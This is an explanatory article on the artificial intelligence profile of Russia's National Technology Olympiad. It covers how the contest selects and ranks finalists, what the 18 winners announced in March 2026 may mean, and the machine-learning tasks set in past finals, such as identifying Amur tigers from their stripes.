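# The Artificial Intelligence Profile of Russia's National Technology Olympiad and Its 2026 Winners

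## What is the National Technology Olympiad, and how does its AI profile choose winners?

Russia's National Technology Olympiad (NTO) is an annual engineering contest for school and university students. It has several dozen subject tracks, called profiles, each with its own tasks, partners and final. The artificial intelligence (AI) profile dates from 2019, and its main organiser is the charitable foundation of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. In March 2026 the NTO announced the results of the profile's competition for school students. More than 7,000 took part, 111 reached the final and 18 won.

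In Russian education, an olympiad is a competition for school students whose results can count when they apply to university. Most olympiads focus on a single school subject. Students work alone on a few difficult problems for a few hours, and a jury marks their papers. Every year the Ministry of Science and Higher Education approves a list of the contests that universities may reward, and gives each one a level from I, the highest, to III. The National Technology Olympiad (NTO) has been on the list since 2016, according to the organisers' handbook for the AI profile, *Материалы заданий Всероссийской междисциплинарной олимпиады школьников 8–11 класса «Национальная технологическая олимпиада»* (Бойченко, Воронцов and colleagues, 2025). In the 2024/25 school year the list included 21 NTO profiles, with the AI profile at level III. The benefits of an award in one of them could range from ten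 extra points to admission without entrance exams.

The NTO belongs to this system, but its finalists spend most of a week in teams, building a device or a program for a practical task, often one that a company has helped to write. Moscow Polytechnic University's *Schoolchildren develop unmanned systems for "smart city" in NTO finals* (2026) describes a typical case, the February 2026 final in autonomous transport. More than 40 finalists had to run a model city after an earthquake. Driverless vehicles picked up residents and carried them to safety along roads full of debris, an automatic service centre changed the vehicles' tyres, and a quadcopter assisted. The students wrote all the algorithms themselves.

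Companies sometimes do more than lend equipment or data. ITMO (2025), a university in St Petersburg that hosts several NTO finals, reported that Sberbank's security department helped write the task for the 2025 final in financial software and then assessed the students' work. The task was to build a fraud detection program for the bank's own staff. Judging such a program depends a good deal on what the customer considers useful, whereas anyone can check an answer in a mathematics olympiad.

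The olympiad still includes a subject exam, however. At ITMO's 2025 infochemistry final, 28 students worked through problems in chemistry and computer science before starting on software to predict the properties of synthetic oil, using data from the oil company Gazprom Neft. The AI profile has the same two parts, and its subjects are mathematics and informatics, which in Russian olympiads mostly means algorithms and programming. Finalists therefore have to be good both at solving set problems alone and at getting an engineering project to work with a team within the week.

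### A school contest with a government committee

The contest began in 2015 and was named after the National Technology Initiative (NTI), a state programme for new technology industries. It grew out of a movement of *kruzhki*, the after-school clubs where many Russian children first learn to program or build robots. According to *The NTI Contest*, a page on that movement's website, the contest was meant to help children interested in engineering enter the top engineering universities, and it already had its current three parts: an individual online stage, a team online stage and an on-site final.

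The state has since become more involved. The NTO now operates under a government order of February 2022, and the chairs of its organising committee are unusually senior for a school competition: Sergey Kiriyenko is second in command of President Putin's administration, and Dmitry Chernyshenko is a deputy prime minister. The Ministry of Science and Higher Education coordinates the contest, with support from three other ministries and several state-backed bodies, including the youth organisation Movement of the First. A dedicated NTO centre at the Higher School of Economics, a large Moscow university, manages the contest day to day.

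The main contest is for grades 8 to 11, the last four years of Russian school, when students are roughly 14 to 18. The organisers also run NTO Junior for grades 5 to 7, a contest for university students and a competition of digital portfolios. The AI profile whose results came out in March 2026 is part of the main contest.

For the eleventh season, that of 2025/26, the best tally is in MSUPE's *463 School Students Become Winners and Prize-Winners of the National Technology Olympiad* (2026), a notice from the Moscow State University of Psychology and Education, which hosted one of the finals. More than 2,100 people reached the finals. School students competed in 34 profiles and university students in seven, and the finals stretched over three months at 24 universities and technology companies in 11 cities. At the end 463 school students and 80 university students, from 59 Russian regions and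 Kazakhstan, held the title of winner or prize-winner. (In September 2025 the organisers had advertised 35 school profiles, so one seems to have dropped out or merged with another along the way.)

Moscow Polytechnic University reported 226,000 applications for the season. There were 2,100 finalists, or just under one for every hundred applications. The odds for older students were probably better, because the 226,000 may well include younger children in NTO Junior, which has its own finals.

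Chernyshenko said in April 2026 that more than 1.1 million people had taken part over eleven years. The handbook for the tenth season gives a figure of more than 880,000 since 2015, and adding the eleventh season's 226,000 applications brings the total to 1.106 million. The close match suggests that the organisers add up each season's applications. If so, a student who enters in grades 9, 10 and 11 counts three times, and someone who registers in September but never opens a problem counts as a participant.

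### The bank behind the AI profile

Sber is the brand name of Sberbank, a bank that also runs a large technology business with its own AI team, Sber AI. The Russian state owns half of the bank's shares plus one. The bank's charitable foundation is called *Вклад в будущее* in Russian (*vklad* means both "contribution" and "bank deposit") and uses the English name Investment to the Future.

The foundation works on the profile through its Academy of Artificial Intelligence for Schoolchildren project. According to the news site oboz.info, the academy runs the profile and Sber AI provides the expertise. Investment to the Future's *The final of the National Technology Olympics on Artificial Intelligence*, on the 2024 final, describes a slightly smaller role for the academy, with the competition held "in cooperation with" it. The accounts probably differ because of how the NTO divides its work.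 The central organisers control the calendar, the three stages and the general rules, while each profile's team sets the problems and adds its own rules.

Other profiles have similar arrangements with other companies. Yandex, the Russian search and technology group, and the social media company VK supported the 2025 final of the big data and machine learning profile, which is separate from the AI profile but easy to confuse with it. Sberbank also backed the financial software profile at ITMO. The AI profile stands out mainly for its size. It had 104 finalists in 2024, about twice the robotics profile's record of 50, set in 2026.

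According to Бойченко and colleagues, the profile aims to give school students practical skills in machine learning and deep learning (the training of large neural networks), using problems that matter to science and business. They say it is also meant to help supply the Russian market with qualified AI staff, in line with the country's national strategy for artificial intelligence. Sber hires such staff itself, so the foundation's charitable work fits the bank's recruitment needs. Because the state controls the bank, the distinction between "government contest" and "industry partner" is also less clear in this profile than in one that a private robotics firm supports.

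### From registration to a place in the final

The handbook for 2024/25 sets out the AI profile's rules in most detail. *Национальная технологическая олимпиада* (2025), a presentation by the same club movement, Кружковое движение НТИ, outlines the same three stages for 2025/26: one individual, one in teams online and one in teams on site. Thresholds and the value of particular tasks may have changed between the two seasons, but the stages apparently did not.

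Any student in grades 8 to 11 may enter, including students from Belarus, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and several other countries. The organisers tell newcomers that they can start without special knowledge and learn as they go. To help them, the organisers offer online courses, past problems and webinars with the task writers, and more than 110 schools, clubs and universities serve as preparation sites. The olympiad also has over 7,000 mentors, according to its handbook. A mentor can be a teacher, a parent or an engineer, and doesn't need to know the subject well, because much of the job is keeping track of deadlines and morale.

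In the first stage, students work remotely and individually on a subject round and an engineering round. The subject round covers informatics and mathematics, and in 2024/25 it came in four waves, each with its own problems. Within each wave, students in grades 8 to 11 all had the same informatics problems, but grades 8 and 9 had a different set of mathematics problems from grades 10 and 11. The engineering round has a short educational module and tasks that introduce the profile's theme.

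Students could also earn extra points through TechnoGTO, a set of technological literacy tests that the organisers run on subjects such as fact-checking, cybersecurity and the use of drones. For the 2025/26 season, each test a student had passed by 29 October 2025 added two points to their first-stage result. How much two points helped depends on the profile's threshold.

Each profile sets that threshold for itself. Under the 2024/25 second-stage rules for another profile, Nuclear Technologies, everyone above the profile's threshold went through, as did people with awards from certain partner contests and the previous year's finalists in the same profile (НТО, 2024). If the AI profile has a similar clause, some of its finalists are returning competitors who did not need to pass the first stage again.

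Teams form in the second stage, which is still remote. Students first work individually on tasks that test whether they have the skills for the profile, then move on to a team task. In 2024/25 the AI profile had one individual problem and one team problem. Students look for teammates and divide up the roles during the stage, and mentors sometimes find them partners in other regions. In the 2024 AI final, all five winning teams were pairs, and the first-place pair consisted of one student from Arkhangelsk and one from St Petersburg.

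In Nuclear Technologies, teams were larger, with three or four people, and the suggested roles were mathematician, programmer and physicist. Individual tasks were open from 14 to 30 November 2024 and the team task from 1 to 16 December. Until 6 December, students could switch teams and take their points with them. A student who found no teammates could continue alone, but according to the rules had a low chance of reaching the final.

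For each task, a team receives the best score that any member got in any attempt, and the team's total is the sum of these scores. Each task allows 15 attempts. The individual tasks are worth 100 points in total, and the team task is worth another 100.

In an invented example, Anna, Boris and Vera form a team, and each of the four individual tasks is worth 25 points. Anna scores 25, 10, 0 and 20, Boris scores 15, 25, 5 and 0, and Vera scores 0, 20, 18 and 10. The team's best marks on the four tasks are 25, 25, 18 and 20, which add up to 88. If the team then earns 64 points on the team task, it finishes with 152 out of 200. Anna alone would have had 55 points from the individual tasks. If a second team had three all-rounders who each scored 15 on every task, each would have 60 points, more than Anna, Boris or Vera. Their team would also have only 60 from the individual tasks, because its best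 mark on every task would be 15. A formula like this rewards participants for finding teammates whose strengths differ from their own.

It also gives participants an incentive to join a strong team and do nothing. Under the rules, if the other members write to the organisers to confirm that someone contributed nothing, that person loses the team's results, including a place in the final. Identical solutions from two teams count as plagiarism.

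The Nuclear Technologies rules also forbid students to copy code or solutions from generative models, and a suspected team can be disqualified or invited to an interview. It is unknown whether the AI profile had the same ban in 2025/26. Such a ban would be hard to enforce in any profile, since students do both qualifying stages at home on their own computers. The last stage is therefore also the organisers' first chance to watch the contestants work.

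### The final and its two rankings

The final takes place in person. It lasts five or six days according to Бойченко and colleagues and six according to the 2025 presentation, while the 2024 AI final took five. It includes another subject round, again with the same informatics problems for all four grades and separate mathematics problems for younger and older students. The engineering round is the main event, and in 2024/25 it required students to write software to recognise individual Amur tigers in photographs.

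Juries grade the week of engineering work differently in each profile. According to ITMO, teams in the 2026 robotics final programmed a robot to explore a maze and find markers on its walls. Part of the grade depended on how many markers the robot found during the demonstration and how accurate its map was, with penalties for collisions. Experts at Yandex determined the other part by assessing the quality of the code, the design of the solution and how the team had divided the work.

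This process produces two rankings, which are easy to confuse in news reports. Judging by published accounts, the team ranking covers only the engineering task. The individual ranking determines who is a winner and who is a prize-winner, a lower award that English pages often translate as "runner-up". In the 2024 AI final, the individual awards carried university privileges, and the best teams received the prize fund.

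The individual ranking evidently draws on both rounds, because teammates share an engineering result but can receive different awards. In 2024, Georgy Kvaratskhelia and Asgat Akmayev formed the team that came fourth, but Kvaratskhelia was an individual winner and Akmayev a prize-winner. The difference probably came from the subject round, where each worked alone.

The handbook's closing chapter, on the criteria for winners and prize-winners, is the place to look for the weight of each round in 2024/25. The 2024 results list suggests, though only roughly because it gives places without points, that the team result counts heavily relative to mathematics and informatics. All eight individual winners came from the five winning pairs. The other two members of those pairs were prize-winners, along with 16 participants from the remaining teams.

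The neurotechnology profile had a similar result two years later. Both individual winners were on the winning team of four, and their two teammates became prize-winners, according to MSUPE's *The Final of the NTO Olympiad in "Neurotechnologies and Cognitive Sciences"* (2026).

This may be because the engineering mark weighs so heavily that a student cannot win without a very good team, or because the strongest students find one another during the second stage and would have won anyway. Probably both are true to some extent. As an invented example of the first effect, if the two rounds counted equally, a student with 65 points in the subjects and 90 in the team task would average 77.5 and beat a student with 90 in the subjects and 55 in the team task, who would average 72.5. For a student aiming for the title of winner, choosing a partner in November may matter as much as another month of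 practice problems.

Across three finals, the line between the two awards seems to depend more on quotas than on any fixed pass mark.

| Final | Finalists | Winners | Prize-winners | All awards as a share of finalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2024 (Investment to the Future) | 104 | 8 | 18 | 25% |
| Neurotechnology, 2026 (MSUPE) | 36 | 2 | 7 | 25% |
| Robotics, 2026 (ITMO) | 50 | 3 | 9 | 24% |

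The seven prize-winners in neurotechnology include a student from Kazakhstan whose award the university mentions separately. In robotics, a thirteenth award would have raised the share of finalists receiving awards to 26%. In all three finals, that share was a quarter or just under, and winners made up less than 8% of finalists. Across the whole eleventh season, 543 of a little over 2,100 finalists received awards, which is also about a quarter. Three finals are a small sample, but it seems unlikely that the juries arrived at these numbers by judging the quality of the work alone.

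If that is right, winning depends on a student's rank among the finalists, and a strong year produces no more winners than a weak one. A final with 111 students would then have room for about eight winners and 27 awards in all. The 18 "winners" of March 2026 match neither figure.

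## What was announced in March 2026, and what do the numbers mean?

The three figures available for the AI profile from March 2026 are more than 7,000 participants, 111 finalists and 18 winners. The exact date, venue, leading teams and finalists' home regions are unknown, as is anything officials said at the awards. A notice from MSUPE dated 24 April covers the whole season and has no separate figures for AI. In it, the education minister, Sergey Kravtsov, praises the olympiad for finding talent early and letting students try real engineering.

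### Eighteen winners of what?

People use the word "winner" for several different groups in this contest, so the ratio of 18 winners to 111 finalists may be misleading. Taken at face value, it means that 16% of finalists won, or about one in six, which would be an unusually high share. The counts for these groups can differ widely, as shown by the 2024 figures below from Investment to the Future's *The final of the National Technology Olympics on Artificial Intelligence took place*.

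| What the 18 could be | Size of the same group in 2024 | Share of the 104 finalists in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual winners | 8 | 8% |
| Members of the winning teams | 10 | 10% |
| Prize-winners | 18 | 17% |
| Individual winners and prize-winners together | 26 | 25% |

The literal reading, 18 individual winners, is the hardest to believe. It would mean that the share of finalists who won was double the profile's 2024 share and nearly three times the share in the robotics and neurotechnology finals of the same season, which was about 6%. The jury may have had a reason to make an exception for AI, but there is no sign of one.

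Perhaps the 18 are everyone who received an individual award. The foundation has used "winners" this loosely in English before. Its page on the 2024 final says six regions, including Novosibirsk Region, had an "equal number of winners", but Novosibirsk Region had no individual winners that year. It had two prize-winners, and whoever wrote or translated the sentence counted them as winners. However, 18 is well below the 27 or so awards expected if the usual quarter of finalists received one. The number of awards would have had to fall by eight since 2024 even though the final grew.

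The 18 could also be the members of the winning teams, whom the foundation calls winners of the team event whatever their individual awards. Five pairs won in 2024, so a total of 18 would need more winning teams or larger ones. The 111 finalists cannot all have competed in pairs, because 111 is odd. Both 111 and 18 are divisible by three, so the final could have had 37 teams of three, six of which won. The divisibility is weak evidence for teams of three, since a third of all whole numbers are divisible by three.

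Prize-winners fit best on arithmetic alone. There were 18 of them in 2024, and 18 prize-winners plus eight or nine winners would give 26 or 27 awards in 2026, almost exactly the usual quarter. The Russian word for a prize-winner, *призёр*, is also easy to mistranslate as "winner". However, organisers rarely announce the second-level award without the first.

It is unclear which of the last two readings is correct. Under either, there were probably about eight individual winners, as in 2024, and a finalist's chance of winning the title was closer to 7% than 16%.

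### How hard is it to reach the final?

The organisers said that more than 7,000 students took part, and 111 reached the final. That is at most about 1.6%, or one in 63. It is unclear what a student had to do to count as a participant, and this matters more than the exact total.

Students probably counted as participants once they registered. In its account of the 2023/24 season, the foundation Investment to the Future says that more than 6,300 people joined the AI profile, and in the next sentence ranks the profile first among the olympiad's 41 disciplines by registrations. Olga Petrova, a deputy minister of science and higher education, then gave the same 6,300 as the number who "participated". The foundation never gives a smaller figure for students who submitted a solution.

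Officials again treated applications as participants in November 2026, at the awards for the All-Russian AI Olympiad, a separate state contest. The Moskva news agency's *Двое школьников из Москвы стали призерами Всероссийской олимпиады по ИИ* (2026) reports that the olympiad received 69,000 applications. At the awards, Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko said that almost 70,000 "kids" had competed for 60 places in the final. By that evening, Ольга Мамонова (2026) had reported for the news site Vesti, in *Чернышенко: почти 70 тыс человек стали участниками Всероссийской олимпиады по ИИ*, that almost 70,000 people had taken part.

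The difference matters to anyone who uses the 1.6% to judge their chances, because online contests are easy to abandon. If, to take an invented example, only 4,000 of the 7,000 submitted at least one solution, then 2.8% of active contestants, or one in 36, reached the final. If only 2,000 did, the share would be one in 18. The real number is unknown, but any plausible figure would put the chances of a student who submits solutions above 1.6%.

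The average also covers large differences between students, since beginners in grade 8 compete with experienced programmers in grade 11. Students do not advance independently either, because when a pair falls short in the second stage, both members are eliminated.

Despite the AI profile's popularity, its final does not seem harder to reach than others in the NTO. In the 2025/26 season, 1.6% of applications to the AI profile led to a place in the final, compared with just under 1% across the whole olympiad. Part of that gap may come from NTO Junior entries in the olympiad's total, but the AI final is also large. The season's 2,100 finalists average about 51 for each of the 41 profiles (34 for school students and seven for university students), and AI had more than twice that many.

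### Growth since 2019

The profile has grown steadily but not quickly. More than 27,000 students took part in its first five seasons, an average of about 5,400 a season, with 6,300 in the fifth. Two seasons later, 7,000 took part, an increase of 11%, or a little over 5% a year. If the season in between had a similar number, the profile has now passed 40,000 entries since 2019, from fewer individual students.

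| Season | Entrants | Finalists | Entrants per place in the final | Where the finalists came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably before 2023/24 | Unknown | 99 | Unknown | 29 Russian regions and five other countries |
| 2023/24 | More than 6,300 | 104 | About 61 | 28 Russian regions |
| 2024/25 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2025/26 | More than 7,000 | 111 | About 63 | Unknown |

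The first row comes from RIA Dagestan's *Dagestan schoolboy wins National Technological Olympiad in artificial intelligence*, which reports on a final with 99 participants but gives no date. The final is more likely to be from an earlier season than from 2024/25, whose row is empty, although its size would be about right for that season. The 99 finalists worked on a problem that combined computer vision, language processing and knowledge graphs (databases of facts and the links between them), while the 2024/25 finalists had to tell Amur tigers apart in photographs. The prizes were also smaller than in 2024, with a top certificate of 500,000 roubles rather than 650,000. Neither clue is conclusive, because journalists can describe one task in different ways and organisers can cut prizes.

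The three known finals are close in size, with 99, 104 and 111 finalists. Places are limited because everyone works on site for most of a week, and the organisers seem to aim for about a hundred. Between 2023/24 and 2025/26, the number of finalists grew by 7% and the number of entrants by 11%, so the number of entrants per place rose from 61 to 63. That change is too small to mean much, since both seasons' totals are rounded.

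If the final stays at this size, the share of registrants who reach it will fall as registrations grow. Whether the contest also becomes harder will depend on how many of the extra entrants are well prepared, because students who register and never return lower that share without adding competition.

### Where the finalists come from

The home regions of the 2026 finalists are unknown, so the 2024 figures from Investment to the Future are the best guide. Students from 84 Russian regions entered that season, along with some from Kazakhstan, Moldova and Uzbekistan, but finalists came from only 28 regions. Of the 104 finalists, 55 came from three regions: Moscow (26), St Petersburg (16) and Novosibirsk Region (13). The other 25 regions averaged about two each.

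Moscow has about one in eleven of Russia's people but took a quarter of the places. Novosibirsk Region is even more overrepresented, with roughly one in fifty of the population and one in eight of the finalists. Its long tradition of specialised science schooling around its research institutes is probably part of the reason. Without the number of entrants from each region, it is impossible to say whether students there did better than others or just entered in larger numbers.

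The 2024 awards were much less concentrated geographically than the places in the final. The foundation lists a home town for every winner and prize-winner, so the awards can be sorted by region.

| Region | Finalists | Winners | Prize-winners | Share of finalists with an award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 26 | 0 | 2 | 8% |
| St Petersburg | 16 | 3 | 2 | 31% |
| Novosibirsk Region | 13 | 0 | 2 | 15% |
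| All other regions | 49 | 5 | 12 | 35% |

Moscow sent more students to the final than any other region but had no individual winners. The city received two awards, while a share proportional to its number of finalists would have been six or seven. Three of the eight winners lived in smaller towns in Moscow Region, which surrounds the capital and is counted separately, and one prize-winner came from a village in Oryol Region.

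One possible explanation is that Moscow's schools and clubs are good at getting many students through the online stages, while a region with one or two finalists tends to send only its best. Chance may also have played a part, since this is a single season and a couple of teams having a bad week can change a region's tally.

The undated final included students from 29 Russian regions and from Azerbaijan, Belarus, India, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The winner in RIA Dagestan's report was in grade 11 at secondary school No. 2 in the town of Kaspiysk. The two individual winners of the 2026 neurotechnology final attended lyceums, the more academic type of Russian secondary school, in St Petersburg and Novosibirsk. So a student can win without attending one of the best-known schools, though how often this happens in the AI profile is unknown.

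The closest evidence on geography for 2026 is from the All-Russian AI Olympiad, which draws on the same age group. Moscow had 14 of its 60 finalists, or 23%, the Moskva news agency reported, and St Petersburg had six. Moscow's share is close to its 25% in the NTO's AI profile two years earlier, so its share of the 111 was probably not much below a fifth.

### Girls in the final

The foundation did not say how many of the 111 finalists were girls, and it gave no figure for 2024 either. Judging by first names, one of the 26 students who won individual awards in 2024 was a girl. The organisers also gave a special prize for girls called "ML Lady" (ML stands for machine learning), alongside others such as "It's Not About Age" and "This Is Family". This suggests that they had noticed how few girls ranked near the top.

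In 2026 the All-Russian AI Olympiad did report how many of its finalists were girls. There were two among 60, and one became a prize-winner. The NTO's profile may have a higher share of girls, because students enter it in teams, whereas the All-Russian final consists of two six-hour individual rounds. But the 2024 awards give little reason to expect a large difference. It is also unclear when girls drop out. If few register, the remedy lies in schools and clubs, but if many register and few get through, the organisers would need to look at their online stages. A count of girls at registration and after each stage would show which is the case, and the organisers presumably have the data.

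## What do finalists have to build?

The task of the March 2026 final is unknown, as are its data, computing power, time limit, scoring metric and best results. It was probably similar to earlier finals, because the organisers seem to keep the format and change the subject. In past years finalists have searched for cancer drugs, combined image recognition with a database of facts, and identified individual tigers. Each time they worked with machine learning models, programs that learn patterns from examples. The 2025 tiger final is by far the best documented, because the NTO has published its data, its scoring formula and the winning team's code.

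### Molecules that carry radiation to a tumour

The 2024 finalists looked for new radiopharmaceuticals, drugs that contain a radioactive atom. Doctors use them to find a tumour on a scan or to destroy it from close range. A typical one has a part that sticks to a protein common on cancer cells and another part, called a chelator, that keeps hold of the radioactive metal atom on the way to the tumour. It is unclear whether the students designed whole drugs or only one of these parts.

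Testing such molecules in a laboratory is slow and expensive, and requires scientists from several fields. According to Investment to the Future, the students used generative models to propose new molecules and other machine learning models to predict their properties and estimate how promising they were as medicines. The foundation does not describe the data or the scoring, but such systems usually work in similar ways.

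A molecule first has to be put into a form that a model can process, such as text. In a notation called SMILES, letters stand for atoms, and adjacent letters stand for bonded atoms. SMILES usually leaves out hydrogen, because software can work out where it belongs. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, has two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom in a chain, so it is written CCO. Parentheses mark a branch and an equals sign marks a double bond, so acetic acid is CC(=O)O.

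A generative model can learn this notation much as a language model learns English. It trains on many known molecules, learning to predict each character from the ones before it. To propose a new molecule, it picks a first character, then adds likely next characters until it predicts the end of the string. After CC(=O, for example, a closing bracket should be very likely, because an oxygen atom with a double bond has no bonds left. Some strings will still describe impossible molecules, such as one containing a carbon atom with five bonds, but ordinary chemistry software can discard them.

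The other option is a graph, in which atoms are points and bonds are lines. Ethanol has three points and two lines (again leaving out hydrogen). A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each atom and repeatedly updates each list using those of the neighbouring atoms. After one round, the numbers for ethanol's middle carbon reflect the oxygen beside it, and after two rounds those for the end carbon do as well. The network then merges the lists and computes a property from the result. Graphs also avoid the text format's problem of allowing several spellings for one molecule, such as CCO and OCC for ethanol.

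The property model learns from molecules that chemists have already measured, and its predictions make it possible to rank the new ones. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, each property has a score from 0 to 1, and binding counts for 50% of the total, grip for 30% and safety for 20%.

| Candidate | Binding to the tumour | Grip on the radioactive atom | Safety for healthy tissue | Total |
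|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

Candidate A binds best but comes last because it tends to lose its radioactive atom before reaching the tumour. If the weights were 70%, 20% and 10%, A would come first with 0.77, ahead of B with 0.74. The choice of weights is a medical judgement, and a team that copied them without thinking could rank its molecules in a useless order.

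The more candidates a program generates, the more its selection favours the property model's mistakes. If it generates 100,000 molecules and keeps the ten with the best predicted scores, many of those ten will be there because the model overrated them. Researchers can reduce the effect by discarding molecules that are too unlike the training data, or by requiring several separately trained models to agree, but only laboratory tests can show whether a molecule has the predicted properties. Olga Petrova, the deputy minister, told the finalists that their solutions would significantly accelerate research. That was an optimistic claim about five days of work on a computer, and it is unknown whether any chemist has tried to make one of the students' molecules.

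### Questions that a picture alone cannot answer

The undated final that RIA Dagestan reported on combined computer vision, language processing and knowledge graphs, so finalists probably had to build software that uses stored facts to answer questions about pictures.

A knowledge graph stores each fact as two things and the relation between them. "The Hermitage is in St Petersburg" becomes a line from the point "Hermitage" to the point "St Petersburg", labelled "located in". Because many facts share points, a program can follow one line after another to find facts that nobody stored as a single entry.

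Suppose a user uploads a photograph of the Bronze Horseman, the statue of Peter the Great in St Petersburg, and asks when its sculptor was born. (The example is invented, and the contest's real questions are unknown.) The computer vision model matches the photograph to the entry "Bronze Horseman". The language model converts the question into two steps, "sculptor" and "year of birth". The program looks up the statue's sculptor in the graph and finds Étienne Maurice Falconet, then looks up his year of birth and finds 1716.

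The system can be relied on only if every part of this chain works. If the vision model and the language model are each right 90% of the time and the graph contains the necessary facts in 95% of cases, the system will answer about 77% of questions correctly, assuming independent errors. A team with limited time therefore has to find out which part fails most often before it tries to improve anything.

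Large AI models that accept both pictures and text can now answer many such questions directly. The graph still has the advantage that a person can see which stored fact produced the answer and correct it if it is wrong.

### Telling tigers apart

For the 2025 final, students helped zoologists count Amur tigers, an endangered species in Russia's Far East. Researchers monitor the tigers with camera traps, which are placed in the forest and take photographs when something moves. An expert can recognise each tiger by its unique stripes, but doing this by eye takes a long time. The finalists had to write software that takes one photograph of a tiger and finds others of the same animal.

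The whole 2024/25 season prepared students for this problem. In the first stage, they sorted camera-trap photographs into groups of similar animals, with all deer in one group. In the second, each student built a detector that drew a box around every animal and identified its group. Teams then built a classifier for 21 species, including the snow leopard and the marmot. Before the final, the organisers held a training hackathon on tracing each animal's outline. Students who had not qualified for the final could also join.

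The second stage's scoring shows how much a metric can influence what students build. For the detector, the platform compared each predicted box with the correct one by dividing the area of their overlap by the total area they cover. It then checked the result against ten thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the prediction is 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 8,000 square pixels and the total area is 12,000. The ratio is 0.67, which passes the four lowest thresholds and fails the other six. A detector that finds every animal but draws sloppy boxes therefore loses many points.

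The species classifier had a different pitfall, because a model could identify most photographs correctly and still score poorly. Its metric, macro F1, averages the model's scores for each species, so rare species count as much as common ones. Each score combines the share of that species' photographs the model finds with how often the model is right when it names the species. If a test had 900 photographs of hares and ten of manuls (a small wild cat), a model that always answered "hare" would be right 99% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.5 because its score for manuls would be zero.

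In the final, students worked in pairs. Бойченко and colleagues suggest that each pair needs a data analyst, who finds and explores data, and a data scientist, who trains the model. Students used modest laptops with an Intel Core i3 processor and 16 gigabytes of memory, and did the heavy computing in the cloud on an Nvidia V100, a graphics processor first sold in 2017.

The pairs received photographs labelled with the tiger's name, the side of its body in view and the series the photograph belonged to. The organisers had divided the data by animal, with about 70% of the tigers for training and 30% for testing. Because none of the test tigers were in the training data, the model had to learn to compare stripes in general rather than memorise the names of particular tigers.

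The usual method is metric learning. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training adjusts the network so that photographs of the same tiger get similar lists. For example, if each list had only two numbers, two photographs of one tiger might become (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), and a photograph of another tiger might become (0.1, 0.9). The first two are about 0.14 apart, and the first and third are about 1.13 apart, so the program would match the first two. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. The real photographs were also harder to match, because some were blurred or taken at night, and in others a tree hid part of the tiger. A tiger's left and right sides also have different stripes, so a photograph of one side is little help in recognizing the other.

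For each test photograph, a team submitted a list of all the test photographs, from the most similar to the least similar. The platform scored each list in three steps:

1. It removed every photograph from the same series as the original. A camera trap often takes several pictures within seconds, and matching those would be too easy.
2. It kept only the first photograph of each remaining tiger.
3. It gave 1 point if the correct tiger came first, 0.9 if it came second, 0.8 if third, 0.7 if fourth, 0.6 if fifth and nothing if it came lower.

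Suppose the original shows tiger A, and the list begins with A from the same series, then B, B again, C, and A from another series. After the first two steps, the order is B, C, A. The correct tiger is third, so the team gets 0.8 points. Because of the second step, placing twenty photographs of B ahead of A lowers the score no more than placing one. The team's final score is the average over all the test photographs.

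### From the baseline to the winning entry

The organisers gave every team a baseline to start from, a simple program that trained a model and produced a valid submission. It used ResNet-50, a standard image recognition network from 2015, and a free software library for metric learning.

A pair called "feel the asi" won with a score of 0.9743 out of 1. They used the same library as the baseline but replaced ResNet-50 with networks from the newer EfficientNet family, and trained several versions with different image sizes. For some versions they added ATRW, a public collection of Amur tiger photographs. They also trained some on all the available data, including the part teams normally set aside to check their progress. More data usually produces a better model, but a team that sets nothing aside can no longer measure how good the model is, so it makes sense to do this only after the other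 decisions are final.

Бойченко and colleagues give no score for the baseline, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The winning score came from the private part of the test, which decides the final ranking and which teams cannot use to tune their models. That part probably contained 214 photographs, or a multiple of 214, because the score matches 208.5 points from 214 photographs to ten decimal places (0.9742990654).

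If so, the winners lost 5.5 points in total. Their program may have put the wrong tiger first for as few as seven photographs, five of which scored nothing, or for as many as 55, with the right tiger always in second place. In the first case, the program's top suggestion would usually be right, while in the second a zoologist would need to check the top two, which is still much faster than searching a whole catalogue.

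With so few photographs, a patient team could also have matched the tigers by eye. The rules therefore banned labelling by hand and required every team to submit a solution that the organisers could reproduce. In the detection task of the second stage, students had uploaded their program, and the platform ran it without internet access for up to ten minutes on each part of the test. This checked that the predictions came from a model. In the final, teams uploaded only their lists of matches, so the organisers had to rely on inspecting the code afterwards.

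### The exam alongside the project

The problems in the subject round have less to do with AI than their wording suggests. One informatics problem from the 2022/23 final (available at olimpiada.ru) is about a voice assistant that guides a pedestrian through a city, but it is a standard problem of finding the shortest path through a grid. In another, about a music service that works out how much a user will like a song, finalists had to write a program that counts how often certain sequences of numbers occur in a longer sequence.

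The music problem is hard because the song can have 300,000 notes and there can be 100,000 fragments to look for. Checking each fragment at every position could take up to 30 billion comparisons, so students need an algorithm that searches for all the fragments at once. Neither problem requires machine learning.

Some of the mathematics problems are more closely related to artificial intelligence. Students in grades 10 and 11 had to raise a small matrix, or table of numbers, to the 20th power. Most of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication, although the trick here was to notice that the entries are Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the previous two. In the 2025 final, students in the same grades had to find the largest square grid that can be coloured in black and white under a certain rule. The correct answer, 4, earned no points without an example or a proof.

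### What does the score measure when AI can write the code?

The published rules of the tiger final cover outside data, hand labelling and reproducible solutions but do not mention AI assistants, so it is unclear whether the 2025 finalists were allowed to have a chatbot write their code. The rules for 2026 are unknown. If the AI final had a ban like the one in Nuclear Technologies, enforcing it would mean watching the students' screens, because their laptops were connected to the internet and checking that a program reproduces its results does not show who wrote it.

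Every team in 2025 began with a working program, so even then writing code was probably not the main difficulty. The winners did better because they chose their networks, image sizes and extra data well. AI can now help with those choices too, since an agent with access to the data and a graphics processor can write the training code, run experiments, compare the scores and choose what to try next. Unless the organisers prevent this, a high score no longer proves that two students could have done the work by themselves.

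The best teams also become harder to separate. If every pair has a capable assistant, most pairs will probably find the same improvements and finish close together near the top of the scale. In a test with 214 photographs, one complete miss changes the score by less than half a percentage point, so one or two blurred pictures could decide who wins.

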